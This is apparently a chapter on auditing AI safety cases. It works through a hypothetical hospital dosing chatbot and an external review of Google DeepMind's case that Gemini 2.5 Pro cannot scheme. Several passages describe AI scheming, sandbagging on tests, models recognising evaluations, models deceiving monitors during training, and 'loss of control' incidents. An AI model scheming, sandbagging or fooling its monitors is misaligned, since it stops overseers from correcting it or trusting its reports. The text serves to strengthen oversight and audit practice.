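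Auditors most clearly need more access when a developer has kept relevant knowledge to itself. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If that is right, anyone who judged OpenAI's safety case from the publicly known incidents saw only a small part of the record. But even with wide access, an auditor who finds nothing more can't be certain that nothing is hidden. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 audits to miss undisclosed training runs. At AAL-3, auditors could find the major ones by accounting for the company's use of computing power, but they might still miss very sophisticated deception.

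Acceptability is different because more facts would not be enough to settle it. If C2 is true, 400 questions a day produce at most 146 dangerous answers a year. If nurses caught 95% of those 146, they would miss about seven. The auditor can check this arithmetic, but whether seven is tolerable depends on what patients gain from the chatbot and on who is entitled to accept the risk for them.

### How one claim moves when access changes

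On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations, whose staff will work inside the company. Apollo Research will send six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One claim they will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to undermine the controls on them or on their successors.

Someone with only OpenAI's published documents can't test this claim at all. Access to the finished model helps a little, because the assessor can try to provoke subversion. But if none appears, the model may have recognised the test. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version won't be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. It wants outsiders to examine the training run too, including intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour during training and the reward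 signals.

OpenAI has agreed to provide selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of how it intervened. The assessors can use these to look for episodes in which a model deceived a monitor and received a high reward. Many such episodes would be strong evidence against the claim, so it can now be checked against evidence.

If they find none, the remaining obstacles are method and time. A person can read only a tiny share of a large training run. The investigators of the Hugging Face hack had the same problem and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their acknowledgement that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The claim can also become impossible to check again, because OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo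 for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. The assessors would then have to take OpenAI's word for whatever that information covered.

### What an auditor can do

Most devices for handling these claims work better on honest mistakes than on lies.

| Device | Worth with an honest developer | Worth with a developer that wants to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the claim into something testable | High | High if the auditor runs the test, low if the developer does |
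| Ask for an attestation | Moderate | Low, unless lying carries a serious penalty |
| Interview staff separately | High | Moderate if the auditor chooses them, low if the developer does |
| Open a whistleblowing channel | Fairly low | High if many people know the truth and trust the channel |
| Attach a condition | High | Low unless the auditor can see when the condition fails |
| Attach an expiry date | Moderate | Moderate |
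| List the claim as an assumption | High | Low for catching the lie, but the hospital knows what it is taking on trust |

C4 could be reworded as "in a simulated shift, nurses caught the errors we planted". If they caught all 60, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of such errors in a simulation. C1 could become "two separate searches found these 46 hazards". Similarly, on its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research reports that one model had low rates of covert deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance, comparable to those of two earlier OpenAI models, rather than saying that a model has no tendency to deceive.

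A claim reworded so that it can be tested is nearly always weaker than the original, and the top claim may need the original. For example, nurses who know they are in a simulation may check more carefully than they do at four in the morning on a real shift. The auditor has to record which part of the original claim the test left out, so that the rewording doesn't hide it.

**Attestation.** An attestation is most useful when it concerns something the signer can know. The developer's head of safety can attest that, after asking the engineering and support teams on a stated date, she knows of no hazard missing from the log, but nobody can honestly attest that no other hazards exist. She should sign in her own name and say what she checked.

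Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the supplier changed the model after the test. Before signing a statement that the model was unchanged, an honest developer would make enquiries, which would uncover a change half the time. If the developer signs, the auditor should lower the 20% to about 11% (0.2 × 0.5, divided by 0.9). A developer willing to lie would sign either way, so the auditor's estimate should stay at 20%. Penalties can deter lying, but California's fine of up to $1 million for a materially false statement about compliance is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer it covers.

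Readers also need the exact wording of such assurances. METR used a checklist to ask OpenAI for them about GPT-5, but Lucas Sato of METR confirmed that it had redacted the specific language. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, but readers still can't tell how much room for interpretation the wording left.

Attestations can also control what an auditor may publish. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a rule from Apollo's agreement with OpenAI that lets Apollo publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, and Apollo can't see that weekend's logs, OpenAI decides whether the public learns about it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this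 limits its conclusions, which is a real protection because a refusal is evidence.

To examine C4, the auditor should interview a day nurse, a night nurse and the ward manager separately, and ask what each did the last time the chatbot suggested a dose. If the auditor asks whether they follow the policy, they will probably say yes. Separate interviews make an agreed story harder to maintain, because the auditor can ask each person for details that nobody rehearsed.

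A developer can weaken an assessment by choosing the interviewees. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet.

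Staff also have to feel safe speaking candidly. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, auditors should expect less candour in interviews after such dismissals.

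**Whistleblowing.** To guard against a company withholding evidence, Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees and bounties for those who report. These safeguards become more effective as more people know the secret. If 20 employees know that the developer hid three failed test runs, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only three know, the chance is 14%. Fear lowers both figures, so an auditor who hears nothing has learned little unless staff knew about the channel and trusted it.

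**Conditions and expiry dates.** An auditor can limit a claim about the future by attaching conditions and an expiry date. For example, the auditor can accept the case for this version of the chatbot, this drug list and the next three months, rather than for the chatbot's successors. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the schedule to how fast things change, by reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit. An expiry date still applies if a dishonest developer doesn't report a change.

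### The register of assumptions

Whatever remains goes into a register of assumptions, which the auditor gives to whoever has to decide. Each entry states the assumption, what the auditor managed to find out, what would show the assumption to be false, and who has accepted it. For the hospital, it might begin like this:

| Assumption | What the auditor found | What would show it to be false | Who accepts it, and until when |
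|---|---|---|---|
| No serious hazard is missing from the log (C1) | Two searches found 46 hazards, and perhaps four remain | An incident with a cause outside the log | The medical director, until the drug list changes |
| Nurses check answers on night shifts (C4) | Nurses caught all 60 planted errors, in a daytime simulation | Doses given with no lookup in the drug guide | The head of nursing, for three months |
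| The developer has disclosed every dangerous answer it knows of | The developer signed an attestation but refused access to its customer complaints | A complaint from another hospital | Nobody yet |
| The remaining risk is tolerable | The hospital set its threshold before the test | Not a factual matter, though new error figures should reopen it | The hospital's board, for one year |

The entry that nobody has accepted should be discussed before launch. Brundage and colleagues say that if a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Until the developer produces the complaints, the auditor here could treat them as likely to contain dangerous answers. The evaluator Transluce will apply part of this idea at OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to publish what access it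 requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

As with defeaters, a long list of trivial assumptions could hide a serious one, so the register should start with the assumptions whose failure would most weaken the top claim.

### Ajeya Cotra's argument that auditing is premature

For frontier AI, nearly every important claim might end up in the register. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse". Her concern is one kind of risk, that humanity loses control of AI. She thinks verification is a valuable role for outsiders but doubts there is much for them to verify yet.

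Her first premise is that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about this risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Her second is that the science is too young. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on the benchmark. Even forecasts months ahead are unreliable, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development.

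She concludes that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. They would form hypotheses about risk and look for creative ways to test them, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. She expects three benefits:

- Companies would learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they rarely can through private channels.
- Outside scientists, who gain less from fast development, could help to set standards.
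- Readers could tell a competent, tough evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

On the first premise, an auditor can supply some of the missing structure by writing out the claims in a company's prose. In November, Apollo Research proposed assessments built around explicit claims and set out four that it says every safety case must make. Of the four it will assess at OpenAI, one concerns training, and the others are that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are clear, but their wording doesn't give an assessor a method for testing them. An assessor who finds no hidden reasoning still has to work out whether there was none or the detector missed it, so Cotra's second premise still holds.

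Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, responds more generally to the objection that audits are premature. Research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so he favours starting with imperfect practices and revising them often. On that view, an early audit is useful even if it mainly finds that the developer's claims are too vague to check, provided the developer then writes better ones. This doesn't conflict much with Cotra, since the same team could do both jobs. The danger is that readers will mistake an early audit for a mature one.

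Her preference for public evidence faces a stronger objection. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency can't close the gap between developers and everyone else, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluator may need secrecy too, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues. A developer could train its next model on any test questions the evaluator published.

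METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is a good test of both positions. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI development, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which a co-founder said could have helped competitors speed up their research.

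Without confidential access, the public would probably not have had this estimate. This substantially supports Brundage and colleagues' argument. But readers can't judge how good the estimate is, and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". None of Cotra's three benefits applies to the evidence that mattered most. The redaction may still have been right, because evidence that helps a rival work faster could itself increase the risk.

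In its spring assessment of four companies, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It said that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions, and that it had not designed the exercise "to provide robust accountability". METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't check whether its choices were sound.

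Publishing more would not remove the need for trust either. Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, and that METR's Hugging Face report left out its prompts and code. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) points out that outsiders also can't currently confirm that a published transcript is complete. She wants the public to be able to replay tests, with protections for whatever must stay private.

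Confidential access seems the better remedy when outsiders lack information that the developer has. Public evidence helps more when nobody has a reliable method, because other researchers may notice a flaw in the evaluator's reasoning or think of a better test. It also helps the people who would bear the risk decide whether to accept it. Anthropic could give a second evaluator the material behind the redacted part of METR's report and let it publish whether it reached the same estimate. Competitors would learn no more than they do now, and readers would have some check on METR, although it would be a weak one if Anthropic chose the second evaluator too.

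## Reaching a verdict and reporting it

An audit produces many separate findings, but whoever relies on the safety case has a single decision to make. In the pharmacy example, the hospital has to decide whether to switch the chatbot on for its ward nurses. Suppose it ran a one-week trial, and the auditor ended up with these findings:

| Claim | What the auditor found | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| C1: All hazards identified | Two searches found 46 hazards, and perhaps four remain | Supported, with a residual doubt |
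| C2: Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous | One dangerous answer in 6,000, but few questions about patients with failing kidneys | Supported, except for kidney patients |
| C3: Every answer passes the filter | 140 of the trial's 2,800 answers bypassed it through a mobile app | False |
| C4: Nurses check answers | Nurses caught all 60 planted errors, in a daytime simulation | Supported by day, unsupported at night |
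| C5: The deployed version is the tested one | The hash doesn't cover the supplier's model | Neither confirmed nor refuted |

The argument needs all five claims, so good evidence for C1 can't make up for a gap in C3. It would be a mistake to average these findings and report that the case is mostly sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* explains that under Assurance 2.0, one unsupported claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top claim. The auditor therefore traces each problem upwards and asks whether the top claim would still hold.

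Doubts that are harmless individually can also add up. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a code-checking tool that leaves some items for people to review. Ten items might be acceptable, but not 100.

### The arithmetic of confidence

Suppose the developer fixed these problems, and a second audit left the auditor 95% confident in each of the five claims. The top claim needs all five to be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is 0.95 to the power 5, or about 77%. Even if they aren't, the chance that at least one is false is at most five times 5%, or 25%, so the chance that all five are true is at least 75%. It can't exceed 95%, which it would reach only if the five claims were always true or false together. These figures assume that the five claims are enough to establish the top claim, and any doubt about that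 further lowers the auditor's confidence in it.

Confidence in a claim is different from the risk that the claim describes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares confidence to the record of a weather forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 when predicting sun. C2 is like the forecast, and the auditor's 95% confidence in C2 is like the forecaster's record.

Confidence falls further in longer arguments. The same researchers worked through a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Seven components support that claim, so an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the claim. The researchers thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the components. The method also penalises thoroughness, because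 every extra claim that is at all doubtful lowers the total confidence.

Low confidence in a safety case matters most when the harm would be much worse if the case were wrong. Suppose nurses would miss seven dangerous answers a year if the pharmacy case is right, and 60 if it is wrong. With 77% confidence in the case, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula gives 0.77 × 7 + 0.23 × 60, or about 19 a year. Most of those come from the possibility that the case is wrong. If the developer improved the chatbot enough to cut the seven to three, the total would fall only to about 16. Raising confidence to 90% instead would cut it to about 12.

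### How far one test should move the auditor

Suppose the auditor gives C4 a 50% probability before running the simulated shift. Nurses who check answers on the ward would pass with probability 0.95. Nurses who don't might still pass with probability 0.40, since people take more care when someone is watching. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A pass multiplies the odds on C4 by this ratio, so even odds become 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 70%.

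The auditor learned little from the nurses passing the test. A fail would have been much more informative, because it would have cut the probability to about 8% (0.05 divided by 0.65).

To make a pass stronger evidence, the auditor has to make the test harder to pass when the claim is false. They could plant errors on a real night shift without telling the nurses, with a pharmacist ready to stop any wrong dose. If that reduced the chance of a false claim passing from 0.40 to 0.05, a single pass would raise the auditor's confidence in the claim from 50% to 95%. Four passes of the original simulation would raise it to 97% if they were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because nurses who take more care when watched would likely do so all four times.

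The likelihood ratio is the basis of several confirmation measures, which express how well evidence separates a claim from its negation. Bloomfield and Rushby use them to decide whether a piece of evidence is worth including in a case, and only then estimate how probable the claim is.

### Combining the numbers

Bayesian networks can represent claims that depend on each other. The auditor draws a node for each claim or fact and an arrow for each dependency, then supplies the probabilities. In the pharmacy example, the filter and the test graders use the same table of doses. Suppose the auditor is 96% sure the table is right. If it is, C2 and C3 each have a 99% chance of being true, and if it isn't, both are false. Each claim is then about 95% likely. Multiplying these probabilities as if the claims were independent gives a 90% chance that both are true, but the network gives 94%, because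 the two would usually fail together. The auditor can also use the network to decide what to check next. Here, about two thirds of the remaining doubt comes from the table.

A network can give a high probability even when the evidence adds very little. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, software passes its tests and the network calculates a 99.5% chance that it is correct. But their starting assumptions already put that chance at about 98.5%, and incorrect software would have passed the same tests 33% of the time. They say that they made up the numbers, and that the value lies in changing them to see what matters.

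Dempster-Shafer theory lets the auditor leave some belief uncommitted. After interviewing nurses, an auditor might assign 60% to C4 being true, 10% to its being false and 30% to "can't tell". Belief in C4 is then 60%, and its plausibility, which adds the "can't tell" share, is 90%. Suppose the auditor separately assigns 50% to true, 20% to false and 30% to "can't tell" based on the log of lookups in the drug guide. Dempster's rule multiplies the two sets of figures, discards the 17% where the sources contradict each other, and scales the rest up to total 100%. Belief rises to 76% and plausibility falls to 87%.

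This rule assumes the sources are independent. It also hides the contradiction, which the auditor would probably want to investigate because nurses may overstate how often they check. Researchers have questioned the rule and proposed many replacements.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the two simple calculations that gave 77% and 75% above. They no longer do so for general use, because the results come out very low and barely reflect the shape of the argument. Their new method chooses a formula according to how the claims relate to each other, and the choice makes an enormous difference:

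| How the claims relate | Calculation | Result for five claims at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | Add the doubts | At least 75% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 77% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Take the average | 95% |
| Each deals independently with the same concerns | Multiply the doubts | 99.99997% |

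The last row applies only if the defences are independent, though a developer would naturally like to use it. The pharmacy developer could argue that the doubts about the filter and the nurses should be multiplied together because both guard against the same wrong doses. But they aren't independent if nurses rely on the filter, and both could miss a dose that is wrong only for kidney patients. The auditor should settle which row applies before anyone supplies a number.

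### Implausible results

In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published techniques. They changed some of the inputs in the inventors' own examples and looked for absurd results, which they found for nine of the techniques. The other three had no example suitable for this test.

One technique used a Bayesian network to model the argument that a system is safe because its developer has eliminated the listed hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. If the chatbot's developer used a technique like this, it could lose almost all confidence in C1 and see little change in the overall confidence figure.

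Another technique, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, gave a score of 0.77 to an argument covering 21 hazards, even though the evidence for one hazard had collapsed. When the researchers relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

Graydon and Holloway object that hardly anyone had tested whether these techniques give trustworthy answers. They don't claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong. The best attempt, an experiment with 31 master's students, apparently used the same data to tune the technique and to assess it. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results, whether different arguments for the same system score alike, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

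Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should check the logic before calculating anything. An assessor with 0.1% confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument and never do the calculation. Their method also multiplies the result by confidence in the list, so 90% confidence that the developer dealt with the listed hazards and 85% confidence in the list give 76.5%. This answers the counterexamples well, but it shows only that the method avoids some known absurdities, not that its figures are accurate.

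*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to make the inputs more consistent by having language models act as a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities, which could make the estimates easier to reproduce. But as Graydon and Holloway point out, a technique that always reports medium confidence is also perfectly repeatable, so repeatability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

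### When to use words instead

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, who preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. Qualitative and quantitative assessments can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

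A graded verbal verdict is better than a percentage when the probabilities would come from judgement instead of counts, when pieces of evidence overlap, or when people mainly disagree about whether a test measures the right thing. Most findings about frontier AI fit this description, and the external reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case used five verbal categories for much the same reasons. A verbal verdict is also better while serious defeaters are unresolved, because a percentage would suggest that the case is nearly finished.

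The audit criteria should define each grade in advance so that readers understand it as the auditor intended. "Strong support" might mean that the auditor tested the claim directly and no credible doubt remains. "Weak support" might mean that the evidence fits the claim but would probably look much the same if the claim were false.

C2 should keep its number, since that number comes from counting answers. The auditor can report that the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.079% and then describe in words how well the questions match those asked on the ward.

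### Kinds of opinion

Financial auditors choose from four standard opinions, which an auditor of a safety case can borrow with some changes.

| Opinion | On a company's accounts | On a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | They are fair in all material respects | The case supports its top claim |
| Qualified | They are fair except for a stated matter | The case supports its top claim except in a stated respect |
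| Adverse | They are wrong in ways that affect the whole | The case does not support its top claim |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacked the evidence to form an opinion | The auditor lacked the evidence to judge the case |

Qualified opinions need the most care. If a company has misvalued one warehouse, the rest of its accounts may still be useful. But if the top claim of a safety case depends on the filter, an opinion that "the case is sound except that answers can bypass the filter" is close to meaningless. An auditor can make an exception for an essential claim only if something else takes its place, such as a rule that a pharmacist checks every answer that bypassed the filter.

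An adverse opinion doesn't mean that the system is dangerous, since the chatbot might be safe and its developer bad at showing it. An adverse opinion can take less evidence than an unqualified one, because a single bypassed answer refutes C3.

A developer that expects an adverse opinion could withhold evidence in the hope of getting a disclaimer, which sounds milder, so the auditor should report what was withheld and by whom. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, the hospital shouldn't launch after either a disclaimer or an adverse opinion.

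Financial auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and lets the auditor make a positive statement, such as "the case supports its top claim". Limited assurance takes less work and leads to a negative statement, such as "nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the case fails". Readers can easily mistake this for approval, but an auditor could truthfully say the same after looking at very little. At AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, a favourable opinion can usually offer no more than limited assurance.

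For the findings at the start of this section, the opinion could read:

> The auditor gives an adverse opinion with reasonable assurance. The safety case for build 2.3 does not support the claim that dosing errors pose a tolerable risk at this hospital. In the trial week, 140 of 2,800 answers reached nurses without passing the dose-range filter. The auditor found no evidence that nurses check answers at night, and the tests included too few questions about patients with failing kidneys. The auditor could not confirm that the supplier's model is the one the developer tested. The audit did not establish whether the chatbot is more or less dangerous than the printed guide it would replace.

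The developer could respond by sending the mobile app's answers through the filter and limiting the case to day shifts, with a pharmacist checking every answer about kidney patients. If this worked, the auditor could give the revised case a qualified opinion. The exception would be C5, where the auditor still has only the supplier's statement that the model is unchanged. To make up for that, the hospital could ask the chatbot the same 100 questions each week and check whether the answers change.

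### What the report has to state

A reader can't use the opinion without knowing what it covers. The report on the revised pharmacy case would need at least these entries:

| Item | Entry for the revised pharmacy case |
|---|---|
| Version | Build 2.4, with the filter settings and drug list of 1 November |
| Access | Raw test logs, traffic counts, customer complaints and staff interviews, but not the supplier's servers |
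| Untested assumptions | The supplier has not changed the model, and no serious hazard is missing from the log |
| Dissent | The team's pharmacist would also exclude teenagers, because the filter uses adult doses |
| Redactions | The supplier's prices, at the developer's request, with no effect on the opinion |
| Conditions | Day shifts only, weekly fixed questions, and a pharmacist's check for kidney patients |
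| Expiry | Three months after the date of the report |
| Events that call for a new audit | Any change to the model, the drug list or where and when nurses use the chatbot |

The report should also name the team members and give their relevant experience, so that readers can see whether anyone was qualified to judge, say, the grading. Gohar and colleagues include this among their criteria for recording defeaters. They also recommend keeping the challenges that reviewers rejected, along with the replies. If a patient is harmed later, investigators will want to know whether anyone raised the problem and why the others dismissed it.

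The report should explain any dissent as well as record the vote. A count of "three to one in favour" doesn't show, for example, that the dissenter was the only pharmacist on the panel. The dissenter should write the explanation, since colleagues tend to soften it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a standard structure for reports that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would allow the public version to be summarized or redacted, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators get the full text. The public version should mark every omission and identify who requested it. It should also state whether the missing text would change a reader's view of the audit opinion, which only someone who has read both versions can judge.

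*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends pictures over text where possible for senior managers without a technical background. A diagram of the first pharmacy case with C3 in red would probably help the hospital's board more than a page of percentages.

### Keeping the case current

The three-month expiry needs a reason, like any other part of the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask developers to justify how long a case stays valid. For the chatbot, the reason might be that the hospital revises its drug list every quarter.

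If the report sets only a review date, a change in the second week could go unexamined until then. The report should therefore also list which events would affect which claims, so that the auditor can re-examine only the affected part of the case.

| Event | Claims to re-examine |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, or the weekly answers shift | C2, C5 |
| The drug list or the table of doses changes | C1, C2, C3 |
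| An answer bypasses the filter | C3 |
| The hospital extends the chatbot to nights or to another ward | C1, C2, C4 |
| A dangerous answer leads to a wrong dose | C1, C4 and any other claim that the incident contradicts |

The hospital also needs a trigger for C2, and it should be more than one dangerous answer. Suppose a pharmacist reads 100 random answers a day, or 3,000 a month. If the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers were 0.03%, a trigger of one would make the hospital call the auditor back needlessly in most months. A trigger of four a month would cause false alarms in only about 1% of months. If the rate rose to 0.2%, the hospital would have about an 85% chance of noticing within a month, though a rate just above the limit would take longer to notice. The pharmacist would correct every dangerous answer straight away, whether or not it triggered an audit.

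Small changes can add up without any one of them triggering a new audit. After ten minor updates, a system may be quite unlike the version that was audited. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last audited one, not with the version before it.

Some changes in a frontier model's behaviour will be ones nobody thought to monitor. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes this difficulty for new types of cyberattack. A developer may promise to watch for them because it can't predict them, but this unpredictability also means it can't be sure of recognising them. The researchers suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to cope with unforeseen harm.

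A trigger is also useless if nobody acts on it, so the hospital should name someone on each shift who can switch the chatbot off without asking the developer. It should also keep the printed guide on the ward and have nurses use it regularly, because after three months with the chatbot some may be slow to find a dose in the guide.

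## An audit from published documents: Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a research paper by Phuong and colleagues. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, dated April 2026, is an audit of that case by six outsiders who worked almost entirely from published documents.

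### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good aims. It argued instead that the model lacked the ability to do severe harm whatever its aims were. The argument has two halves:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth (the ability to act without its overseers noticing) and at least basic situational awareness (the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment).
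2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. It cited earlier research and its own threat modelling to support the claim that both are required. To check whether the model lacks either, it ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of the awareness tests, in which the task needs a longer answer than the model's settings let it write at once. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing it.

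The second half holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness, but having two ways to be right adds limited confidence because some doubts apply to both sets of tests. The model might have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or the testers might have failed to bring out what it can do. An auditor who was 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness could be 96% confident that it lacks at least one if the doubts were independent, but only 80% if they were all shared. The guidance for Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the notation the reviewers used, discourages either-or arguments because an assessor often needs both parts to reach enough confidence.

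### How the reviewers worked

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the project for three months. DeepMind explained what it meant by the top claim before the reviewers started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, the framework that combines a positive argument with a search for defeaters.

| Step | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Read about safety cases and the method | A common starting point, since some members were new to safety cases |
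| Read the case separately and write down doubts | Early versions of many of the later findings |
| Check the scope, notation and logic | A set of undefined terms and a list of 20 defeaters |
| Model the system | A description with eleven components, only one of which DeepMind had tested |
| Look for routes to severe harm | Four routes, two of which require neither stealth nor situational awareness |
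| Challenge the theory and weigh the evidence | Counter-examples, a check of the cited research, and ratings of the tests |
| Build counter-cases | Three arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion |

The second step was worth the effort. After one reading, every member could see that the case was incomplete, and those with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems. To check the logic, two members each took one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. The resulting list had 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already acknowledged 10 of them, but had not explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

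At the end, the team reviewed its first list of doubts and found a few that nobody had developed. One was that DeepMind had argued about whether the model can scheme, not whether it tends to. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* gives some evidence on tendency, reporting misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. Another doubt was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or can't do, although a model might be able to do it partly or some of the time.

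### Undefined terms and a missing system

In DeepMind's diagram, the top claim is that "model X" in "deployment Y" could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The diagram doesn't mention scheming, although DeepMind repeatedly limits the argument to scheming in the text of the paper. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the wider wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind. The wording matters for the two routes that need neither ability. In one, staff come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems. In the other, an employee gives a model too much access by mistake. Both count against the claim in the diagram, but DeepMind could fairly reply that neither involves scheming.

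DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case. In another 2025 paper it described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers objected that society has not agreed on one, so the developer has to say what scale of harm its case covers. They set their own threshold for a single incident at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale for assessing security risks.

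"Internal deployment" was just as unclear. It could have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind also didn't say which teams would use the model, what for, or who would check its work. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, partly fixes this. It defines internal deployment as release to Google employees only and singles out high-risk uses such as building the company's security infrastructure, but its glossary still has no entry for severe harm.

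The reviewers also couldn't tell what "the model" included. DeepMind tested only the language model, but a deployed model also has memory, tools, access permissions, monitoring software and people who can stop it. A model that seems unaware of its situation in a short test might learn a lot about it from the documents it handles after deployment, so DeepMind's test results may not hold for the deployed system.

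### The premise about stealth

DeepMind claimed that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It inferred that a scheming model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm.

The diagram labels the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. They called this an intuitive analogy. The analogy works only if oversight has been effective with people, AI receives at least as much of it, and AI resembles people in the ways that matter to an overseer. DeepMind's own list of defeaters includes reasons to doubt the last two conditions, for instance that AI can act much faster than people and that developers may save money by checking it less.

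To challenge the first condition, the reviewers gave two main counter-examples:

- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. It caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

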